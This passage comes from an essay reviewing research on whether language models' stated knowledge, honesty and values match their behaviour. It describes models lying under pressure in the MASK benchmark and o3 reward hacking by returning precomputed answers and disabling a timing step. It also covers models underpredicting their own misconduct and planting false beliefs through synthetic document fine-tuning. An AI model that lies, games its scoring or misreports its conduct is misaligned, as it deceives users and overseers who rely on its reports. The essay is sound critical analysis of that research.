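| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

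By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if its internal states give a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if the model had not produced it. The probe's average K beat the best output-based score for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7. It was 14% for Llama 3 and 57% for Gemma 2.

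For 9% of the questions, the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above all the wrong ones. This limits the gain from sampling many answers and letting the probe choose. Doing so raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

The probe may have learned a shortcut, such as favouring answers that repeat a word from the question. Both right answers in the Volvo example do this, and married couples often share a surname. But the gap also appeared for record labels and authors, where such clues are rarer. The right answers in the probe's training data were the model's own top choices, so it could also have learned to favour answers the model was likely to write. That would not explain its success, because it would then have ranked an answer the model never writes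 near the bottom.

However, the definition is generous, since a pupil who can pick the right name from a list but can't recall it would have perfect knowledge of the fact. Gekhman and colleagues compare the models' failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They accept that their measure doesn't account for related facts, such as whether a model that "knows" the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France.

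### Missed hazards in patients' messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report what appears to be a much larger gap. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model 400 messages and notes about patients and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous. The model's answers identified 65 of these (45.1%), while a probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

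AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous message a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. K applies the same comparison to the answers to a single question.

The probe classified about 96% of the messages correctly and the model about 70%, a gap of 26 percentage points. Basu and colleagues instead report a gap of 53 points between what the model knows and what it does, which they get by subtracting 45.1 from 98.2. Overall accuracy is a fairer comparison because those two figures measure different things. The 45.1% is the share of hazards the model caught, which depends on how readily it flags messages. A model that flagged every message would catch 100% of the hazards without any medical knowledge.

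Even that gap is overstated, because the researchers detected warnings by searching the model's answers for phrases such as "call your doctor". The model was writing to a care coordinator and often recommended contacting the patient's doctor instead, which the search missed. A better search showed that the model had flagged 72.9% of the hazards.

The probe also may not have measured medical knowledge. Its AUROC was already 96% at the first of the model's 28 layers, where little processing has taken place, so much of the signal probably came from individual words. The sample is another problem, because a physician invented half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real messages, including 188 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that only distinguished invented messages from real ones would therefore have an AUROC of about 83%.

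Basu and colleagues also altered the model's activations to try to make it catch the hazards it had missed. The best of their four methods pushed the activations towards those of hazards the model had caught. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and undid 4 of 65 correct detections. Another method amplified 20 features associated with hazards and changed no answers. The researchers take these results as evidence that models can know something without acting on it. We would also expect these results if the probe had picked up clues in the text that the model had never combined into a judgement that the patient was in danger.

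Models can also give wrong answers because they have answered a different question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but when X was false, the models gave it only 48.3% of the time, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions, because they often checked whether X was true instead. An instruction not to check facts raised this to 80.7%, which suggests that the original answers understated the models' ability.

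### Whether a probe detects truth

A probe can show what a model takes to be true only if it responds to truth itself rather than to something that usually accompanies truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on a LLaMA model by training probes on simple sentences labelled true or false. The probes did well on similar sentences but much worse on negated ones.

A probe could score sentences by how well their words go together, without detecting whether the sentences are true. Such a probe would correctly give "Paris is in France" a high score, but it would also give one to "Paris is not in France".

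Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that uses no labels. It looks for a feature in the activations that behaves like a probability, so that for any statement x,

p(x) + p(not x) ≈ 1,

and one of the two is close to 1. The method could meet these requirements and still classify sentences poorly. Truth is not the only property that meets them. If a feature tracked what most people believe, or what an encyclopedia would say, it would also give high scores to one sentence in each pair and low scores to the other.

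Adding negated sentences to a probe's training data might fix that failure, but the probe could still fail on conditionals, new kinds of questions, or claims that most people get wrong. Gekhman and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing answers to the same question, so the probe cannot succeed just by detecting how hard the question is. They did not test whether the probe would reverse its ranking if the question asked which company does *not* make the bus. Stricter accounts of belief also require the model to use the information, and neither study shows that it does.

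### Training a model to report what it believes

Developers could try to train a model to report its beliefs instead of reading them from its activations. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of how to do this "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. It is hardest when the model knows more than its trainers, because they can't tell whether its answers are right.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it is correct. The answer y to a question about Y is honest if the model itself considers no other answer more likely:

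P(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the model observes) for every alternative ŷ,

where P stands for the model's own probabilities. A football referee who repeats a good linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful.

One of their examples is a model that learns to say whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training. Two quite different models would then get full marks:

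| Code | Engineer's view | Model that reports its own belief | Model that predicts the engineer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound code, in training | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug, in training | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Bug too subtle for the engineer, after training | correct | faulty | correct |

If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, an honest model and a model that predicts the engineer earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that is indifferent between models that perform equally well may then produce the one that predicts the engineer. If the engineer does make mistakes, and the model can learn to anticipate them, predicting the engineer earns more reward than honesty, so every fully capable model will do it.

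"Impossibility" is a strong word for the result about a perfect engineer, which rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not show how likely honesty is. The result also assumes that the training method evaluates models only by their behaviour, and that the engineer is fallible in some situation outside the training data. The model and its developers must divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. Friedl and colleagues also represent a model's beliefs as a causal picture of the world, without trying to settle whether it really has beliefs. The theorem would not apply if a real training algorithm favoured one of the two models, as it might well do if that model were simpler, though the simpler model might be the wrong one.

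The theorem applies only when a model is judged by its behaviour alone, so it would not cover a method that also examines the model's internal states. The underlying problem could still remain, because people label the sentences used to train a probe. A probe that detects what a person would call true will fit those labels as well as one that detects what is true. The two probes would give different results only where people are wrong, which is where a truth probe would be most useful.

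### Contradicting a neutral answer under pressure

Broersen holds that models cannot lie, because lying requires a belief and a public commitment to its opposite. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) nevertheless set out to count lies in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true.

One test of lying measures a model's belief by asking it a neutral question three times, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For yes-or-no matters, the test adds two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. In a separate conversation, the model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement for an employer. Another model identifies the claim in each response, and a program compares the claims. A model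 that gives the same wrong answer in both conversations is inaccurate but has not lied.

Of ten prominent models, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6%. In a larger group of 27, models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. Computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

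The honesty score may exaggerate this trend. It is one minus the share of lies, so evasions and cases where the model has no consistent belief count as honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently, which gives them more beliefs to contradict. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model that scores 96% might therefore have stated its belief in only 61% to 71% of cases.

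Newer models show that the tendency to lie isn't an inevitable result of scale. By October 2026, the top scores on the leaderboard were about 96%, although many older models remained below 50%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic report from April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), training that model to be honest made it lie less. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models, two of which were much more honest than the old trend predicted, while most still fitted it.

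The models' false statements can't be innocently explained by their not having the right answer, because they had given a different answer to the same question several times when nothing was at stake. Broersen could reply that this is his disconnect again, since the neutral answer did not determine what the model wrote for the press. He could also say that the benchmark writes the intent to deceive into the scenario instead of looking for it in the model. A model playing a dishonest press officer may be no more of a liar than an actor. In some prompts, including about half of those that ask for disinformation, the user explicitly requests the false claim, but that is a weaker excuse, because a human press officer who writes a known falsehood on orders is still lying.

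Ren and colleagues offer GPT-4o's answers about its own responses as further evidence. After each response, they took the model out of its role and asked whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of clear cases. But by then GPT-4o could read its earlier statement and compare it with what it would now say, so it could have recognised the statement as false without having represented it as false while writing it.

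To settle that, researchers would have to look at the model's internal states as it writes. One of Ren and colleagues' experiments comes close to doing this. They calculated how a model's activations differ between instructions to be honest and instructions to be dishonest, then trained an add-on that shifted the activations in the honest direction. The honesty scores of two Llama 2 models rose by 6.6 and 13.1 percentage points. Something in the activations therefore affects whether a model contradicts its neutral answers. It may be a representation of the statement as false, or a more general tendency to go along with the user. Instructing the models to be honest had a similar effect, raising the scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points.

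Broersen's denial is hard to refute if belief and commitment require a mind, but it is less useful as a guide to what models do. A developer needs to know whether a model makes a false statement out of ignorance, which better data might fix, or only under pressure. The developer can use the benchmark to distinguish these cases without deciding what a belief is.

### Why models guess

Models make many false statements without being pressured to. A model asked for an obscure person's birthday may simply produce a date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such errors to both pretraining and post-training.

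Language models learn regular patterns well by predicting tokens, but they can't work out a person's birthday from other facts. A model is unlikely to learn a birthday that appears only once in its training data, though it will have learned that a date belongs in that place in the sentence. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the data, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

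Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". For a model that is 30% sure of an answer, the expected score is 0.3 points for guessing and zero for abstaining. Developers who select models by their scores on these tests will end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

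p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. The model that is 30% sure would expect to lose 1.8 points by guessing, so it should abstain.

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published a month earlier, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because these rates leave out correct answers, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong in about 12% of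 all its responses.

A guess differs from a lie in that the model is not contradicting an answer it would otherwise give, and from hidden knowledge in that the model's internal states may not contain the right answer. The same sentence could be any of the three, so a reader can't tell which it is from the wording alone.

### Whether stated confidence matches a model's choices

A reader could allow for a model's guesses if the model reported how sure it was. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. It should also normally give the answer it rates as most likely.

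Gemma 2 failed on both counts in the Volvo example. When asked whether each answer was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.980 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.941 for "BMW", yet it was far more likely to write "BMW" than "Volvo Buses" as its answer. It also gave "True" a probability of 0.980 for "BMW Group". Volvo Buses and BMW Group can't both be the manufacturer, so their probabilities should not add up to more than 1.

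The "True" score, though, ranked answers better than the probability of writing them did, for every model and every kind of question that Gekhman and colleagues tested. So a model can be better at checking an answer than at producing it, and asking it to check will recover some of what its first answer left out. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked poorly in the same study.

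Smolin and Wilder found a much closer fit between stated probabilities and decisions in the most capable models they tested. Part of the difference from Gemma may come from the task. Their models judged cases whose details were in the prompt, while Gemma had to recall who made a bus. A model's stated confidence may therefore be a better guide to how it will use information in its prompt than to whether it has recalled a fact correctly.

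## Ethics: stated values and conduct

A chatbot asked whether it is wrong to lie to a customer will almost certainly say yes. The answer might show that the model knows what people consider right, just as an anthropologist can describe a community's rules without accepting them. It might express the model's own commitment, which would hold even when lying was easier. Or it might be a prediction of what the model will do when it writes to a customer.

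Even in people, a commitment can differ from a forecast, as when a smoker sincerely resolves to quit but expects to fail. We can test a model's moral knowledge by comparing its judgements with people's. A commitment should affect the model's choices, and a forecast must match how often the model behaves as predicted. Broersen accepts that chatbots discuss ethics fairly well, but denies that what they say about it affects their conduct.

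### A model that cheats and admits it

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that ran as fast as possible. Instead, it wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled a step the scorer needed to time the work. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no each time.

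An illegal chess move may only mean that a model has lost track of the board. Similar confusion does not easily explain o3's cheating, because o3 had to understand the scoring program quite well to exploit it. When METR asked o3 about the cheating afterwards, its answer showed that it could recognise the cheating as unwanted, but not that it had made this judgement while writing the code.

How often o3 cheated also varied by task. METR found cheating in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. It may have cheated less on the software tasks because it knew what users want, or because it had fewer opportunities. Training could explain both the cheating and the admission. Rewarding high scores reinforces whatever raises the score, even if the model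 can explain why the method is wrong.

### The conduct of ethics professors

People who know a lot about ethics don't necessarily behave better either. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors from other departments. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, almost the same as the 38% of all the professors combined.

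These figures don't prove that any individual ethicist was a hypocrite, since the 37% who ate meat could all have been among the 40% who saw nothing wrong with it. The comparison between the groups is more informative, because if moral opinions strongly affected what professors ate, the ethicists should have eaten noticeably less meat than the others.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also looked at voting, charitable giving, answering students' emails and several other matters. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of them. The connection between attitude and behaviour was stronger among ethicists than in the other groups for voting, but weaker for giving to charity.

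Broersen argues that people, though inconsistent, restore consistency once someone points out a contradiction. Nobody pointed out contradictions to the survey's respondents, so the survey does not refute him. But ethicists think about such questions professionally, and reflection alone had apparently not brought their conduct into line with their stricter views. A model that discusses ethics well but behaves no better for it would resemble them in this respect.

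### Stated and revealed values

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. Several studies apply the distinction to language models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, sort these studies into two groups. In one, models' choices persistently differ from the values they state. In the other, which includes work by Chiu and colleagues (2025) and Hua and colleagues (2026), stated values or preferences predict behaviour in particular settings.

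Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, belong to the first group. They put 23 general questions to models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each in ten wordings, and then gave the models concrete choices. If P(A) is how often a model favours principle A in general and P(A | context) is how often its concrete choices fit A, the deviation is

D = |P(A | context) − P(A)|.

The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap looks large partly because the general and concrete questions are often about different things. For example, one general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the concrete version, the model is "Peter" and has to choose between two women. The model's general answer is knowledge about people, not its own preference, so Peter's choice can't contradict it.

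In another example, a model agrees that language models should avoid gender stereotypes and has to complete "The nurse walked into the room. What did _ say?" with "she" or "he". Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to both examples, particularly to describing a forced choice of pronoun as gender bias.

How much freedom a model has in its answers also matters. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The stated rankings came from choices between two values in the abstract, and the revealed rankings came from choices between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues had developed the dilemmas from questions like "Would you lie to save a sick child?"

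When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the rank correlation between its value rankings from abstract questions and from dilemmas was only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers. Forced choices had apparently mixed its firm preferences with arbitrary ones. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to around zero or below. Too few choices remained for a reliable ranking, so the low correlation doesn't show that the models were acting against their values.

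Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the other side in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They tested five leading models on 72 possible recipients of donations, asking each model which recipient it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs. In separate queries, they posed as users who wanted advice on where to donate or help with tasks that would earn money for one of the recipients.

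| Behaviour | Relation to the model's stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Choosing which of two recipients a user should donate to | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions correctly | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, no consistent pattern in the rest |
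| Completing longer tasks with tools | No detectable relation |

"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so the high correlations mainly show that the models rank the recipients consistently. In the reading test, preference had only a very small effect, even where an effect was detectable. One model answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may override these preferences. The longer tasks included only ten recipients, so a small effect there could have gone unnoticed.

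The refusals also show why a model's stated reasons need checking. How often three of the models claimed neutrality depended on their preferences: they did so in 27% to 30% of refusals involving the recipients they liked least, but in only 1% to 2% of those involving the ones they liked most.

The two groups of studies reach different results partly because they compare different things. Slama and colleagues obtained their high correlations by asking about the same recipients twice, whereas Mahajan and colleagues compared abstract values with choices in complicated dilemmas. Blandfort and Pawar cite the work of Chiu and colleagues as evidence that values predict behaviour, while Mahajan and colleagues cite it as evidence of a gap between the two. According to Slama and colleagues, Chiu and colleagues inferred values from choices and related those values to behaviour on another test. One kind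 of choice can predict another even if neither matches the model's stated values.

A model's preferences can be consistent without matching its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single ranking for each model and subject correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices between outcomes, but it also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

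Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested two other possible reasons for the disagreement: how specific the question is and whether the model can still see its answer. They asked 11 models about broad personality traits, such as being cautious, and about specific intentions, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular game. The models then played the game and did three other tasks. Broad traits predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour. When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, specific intentions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in three of the tasks, about as high as in people.

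On the fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers. Someone who knew about this pattern could use a model's stated intention to predict its behaviour, but only by expecting the opposite.

When the model's statement and conduct came from separate conversations, the connection disappeared for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user or a group. The earlier agreement may therefore have depended on the model's own statement being in its input. If so, the statement influenced the model's conduct, but this would not help someone who asks a model about its values in one conversation and uses it in another.

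Giving a model its own statement as input doesn't always help either. Mahajan and colleagues gave models their own stated ranking of the 16 values as a hidden instruction before the dilemmas. For many models, the stated and revealed rankings agreed less with this instruction than without it. A long list of general values may be harder to apply than one intention about a card game.

### Asking a model to predict its own conduct

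A model might describe its behaviour accurately without knowing anything about itself in particular. If most chatbots give in to a user's objections more often on some subjects than on others, a model trained on text about chatbots could predict this pattern and happen to be right about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared models' predictions about themselves with predictions about AI agents in general.

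Seven of the nine evaluations measured demographic bias, sycophancy, choosing a wrong answer for extra points, using forbidden tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, lying under pressure, and blackmail and other serious misconduct. The eighth counted how often a model playing the airline's agent transferred a customer to a human colleague. The ninth measured knowledge of exam subjects, as a non-moral comparison. Six of the 12 entries were small and medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning text.

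Each evaluation covered several conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was an exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar measured the percentage of correct answers in that subject that the model gave up when a user insisted on a different one, then asked the model to predict that percentage. The score was the correlation r between predicted and measured percentages across conditions. It would be 1 if the predictions rose exactly in line with the measurements, and about 0 if they were unrelated. The table gives averages over all models and evaluations.

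| What the predictor sees | Model predicts its own behaviour | Model predicts AI agents in general | Others' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models about themselves) |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (an outside model as analyst) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models about themselves) |

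When the models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. The predictions improved when the models were given the exact items, but their answers to the same question about AI agents in general did at least as well (0.28 against 0.24, a difference that could be chance). Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still. Averaging the other models' actual behaviour, which doesn't require asking any model for a prediction, gave 0.53.

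Blandfort and Pawar also found that models that had seen the items made predictions that correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. As in the tests of self-access in grammar, the models had hardly any advantage in describing themselves.

This might be unsurprising if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour was its own:

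individual share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. The share was about 0.04 for exam knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, but reached about 0.97 in the airline tasks. So in some evaluations there was plenty for a model to know about itself.

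The models may have known a little about themselves. After taking the other models' behaviour into account, a model's own predictions from the exact items still added a little information (a partial correlation of 0.12). But this could also come from reading the items well.

The correlation of 0.04 measures whether a model can predict *where* it is more likely to misbehave. A model that gives the same prediction everywhere scores zero, even if that prediction is nearly right. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to a user in any subject. Blandfort and Pawar also had to leave out nine combinations of model and evaluation in which the model never showed the behaviour, so a prediction of "never" would have been correct. These included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in the blackmail evaluation.

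When models did misbehave, however, they tended to underestimate how often. Given only a description, they predicted rates that averaged 19 percentage points too low, and 42 points too low for using forbidden tools. Part of this was a bias in their own favour. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference fell to 9 points when models saw the exact items. For exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they weren't just choosing low numbers.

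The models might have known how they would behave but not said so. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They asked the smaller models how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, once with the sensitive behaviour on the list and once without it. The difference between the two counts estimates whether a model would engage in the sensitive behaviour, without asking about it directly. These estimates did not predict the models' behaviour at all.

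A model's behaviour can be hard to predict from a description, even when the prediction doesn't rely on what the model says. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios similar to the original evaluations, and the tested model's behaviour in them had an average correlation of only 0.14 with its behaviour in the originals. The exception was the blackmail evaluation, where watching the model in similar scenarios gave a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.19 for asking it.

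The three frontier models were not clearly better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing them, the correlation for predictions from a description was only 0.02 higher. The uncertainty range was −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible. Where frontier models did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better, which suggests a better general understanding of AI systems.

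Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training made the models better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but it also changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

A model's statement "I would not do that" is weak evidence of what that particular model would do. The model might still have good moral knowledge, and even if its values are genuine, it can mispredict its own behavior because it lacks self-knowledge.

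### Whether the gap is widest in ethics

Broersen's third claim predicts that statements and behaviour will disagree most in ethics. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare the two most directly in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*. They wrote 1,225 pairs of questions in four domains. One question in each pair asks for a view, for example whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The other describes a situation, such as planning activities at a summer camp, and asks what the model will do. The table shows how often the two answers matched. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

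| Domain | GPT-4 Turbo | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical values | 84% | 69% |
| Economic theory | 79% | 56% |
| Opinions on debated questions | 74% | 65% |
| Other values, such as making one's parents proud | 67% | 60% |

Agreement was highest in ethics, the opposite of what Broersen predicts. But the moral questions may have been easier, since a model that always picks the more decent-sounding option will be consistent. In economics, a model that knows the theory can still misapply it. The "deeds" are also answers to multiple-choice questions, and if o3 had taken such a test, it might well have chosen the honest way to write a fast program. The models tested are also old by now.

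Gu and colleagues' results differ by model. GPT-4.1 deviated less from its stated principles on moral questions (0.24) than on questions about financial risk and other gambles (0.47), whereas Gemini deviated more on moral questions (0.42 compared with 0.26). There were only four moral questions and six about risk, so a few unusual questions could have produced either result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences that models stated in advance with their choices in games. The mismatch was most consistent for the money a model itself would receive. The mismatch for its partner's payoff and for the environment varied with the game and the model.

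Some of Blandfort and Pawar's results fit Broersen's claim better. When models saw the exact items, they predicted their exam performance with a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.06 to 0.37 in the six evaluations of harmful conduct. The fact that models find the same subjects hard does not seem to explain this difference, because they were at least as alike in where they chose a wrong answer for extra points, and the correlation there was only 0.29. Their training data may contain much more about which subjects are difficult than about when AI systems cheat. If so, the forecasts of conduct are worse because the models lack information, and the difference is weak evidence about whether moral knowledge guides conduct.

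None of these studies includes grammar or chess, so Broersen's full ordering remains untested. Among the domains researchers have compared, ethics ranks anywhere from best to worst, depending on the model and on what counts as behaviour.

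## Training on statements: whether it changes behaviour

A model's statements can match its behaviour without either affecting the other. Researchers can test whether statements affect behaviour by training a model on new ones and seeing whether it acts differently. Meinke and Evans (2023) did this in *Tell, don't show*, using statements that conflicted with the examples in the same training data.

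### Statements against examples

Meinke and Evans trained a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on short exchanges in which a user wants help with, say, an infected ear or a broken chair. The assistant refused every question about a body part, starting with "Sorry", and answered every question about an object, starting with "Sure". The training data also contained statements that the model should answer questions about certain body parts that none of the exchanges mentioned. When a user asked about one of these, the model would refuse if it followed the pattern in the exchanges and help if it followed the statements. Other statements said that the model should refuse questions about certain objects, so a general shift towards helpfulness would not count as success.

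For a body part that the statements told the model to help with, the effect was

log[P("Sure") / P("Sorry")] with the statements − log[P("Sure") / P("Sorry")] without them.

The effect averaged 0.58 over 20 training runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. A model trained only on the examples typically gave "Sure" a probability of about 1% after a question about a body part, and an effect of 0.58 raises that to about 1.8%. (Meinke and Evans put the raised probability at 3%, but that would require an effect of 1.1.) The statements did change the model's behaviour, but the model would still have refused almost every time.

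In a second experiment, models wrote short profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the European teachers in the examples were men, while the statements claimed that nearly all the teachers in some country missing from the examples, such as Italy, were women. Going from 20% women, which would match the examples, to 90%, which would match the statements, would take an effect of about 3.6. The actual effects were smaller:

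| Version of the experiment | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and prompt both name the country | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Prompt names the capital instead | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Statements name only cities, prompt names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Statements say "men" and "women", never "male" or "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Profile gives the teacher's name before the gender | not tested | 0.87 |

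The variations test whether the models had only learned that "Italy" and "female" tend to occur together. The effect shrank when the matching words were missing, so word association probably explains part of it. But the effect didn't disappear, and about half the statements made their point by denying the opposite, as in "There are scarcely any male teachers". Word association alone would have taught the model the opposite of what those statements said.

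Meinke and Evans expected larger models to rely more on statements, but the effect was 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 model and only 0.52 in the largest, which has over 400 times as many parameters.

Broersen imagined a similar conflict, between wrong chess rules and legal games, and concluded that statements and behaviour must be entirely independent. In this test, the examples had more influence, but the statements had some too. The statements were more likely to have an effect here than in his case, because no example showed a teacher from Italy. Every game in his chess texts would contradict the stated rules, so the rules might have no effect on play.

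Another early sign of limits was the "reversal curse", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed to learn that B is A. A model trained only on sentences that name a composer first and her symphony second might be unable to say who wrote the symphony. Models were much better at making this inference when the sentence was in the prompt. So a model may repeat a sentence from its training data and still not use the fact in it as a person would.

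### Planting false facts

Later studies used far more text. Rowan Wang and colleagues (2025) described synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes many documents that take a false claim for granted and researchers train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to test how deeply a model can come to hold such a claim. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model learned by predicting tokens, as in its original training.

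One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, rather than the correct 350°F. The researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The trained models used most of the planted claims in tasks like these. The documents may have included recipes as well as statements about baking, so this is a less pure test of statements than the profiles of teachers, although estimating maintenance spending is very different from writing a recipe.

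The models also kept asserting the planted claims under most challenges. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense made it drop the claim only slightly more often. Models kept asserting the claims through four rounds of debate with Claude Sonnet 4, and often tried to persuade it that the claims were true. When Slocum and colleagues put a persuasive case for the claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the model used the claim in its work but often dropped it under pressure.

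To look inside the models, Slocum and colleagues first used probes trained on ordinary true and false sentences, which tended to classify the planted claims as true. They then planted 20 true and 20 false claims in one model and trained a stricter probe to tell them apart. The results depended on how plausible a claim was:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did models use and defend it? | Did it pass the stricter probe as true? |
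|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | Sometimes |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | Sometimes |
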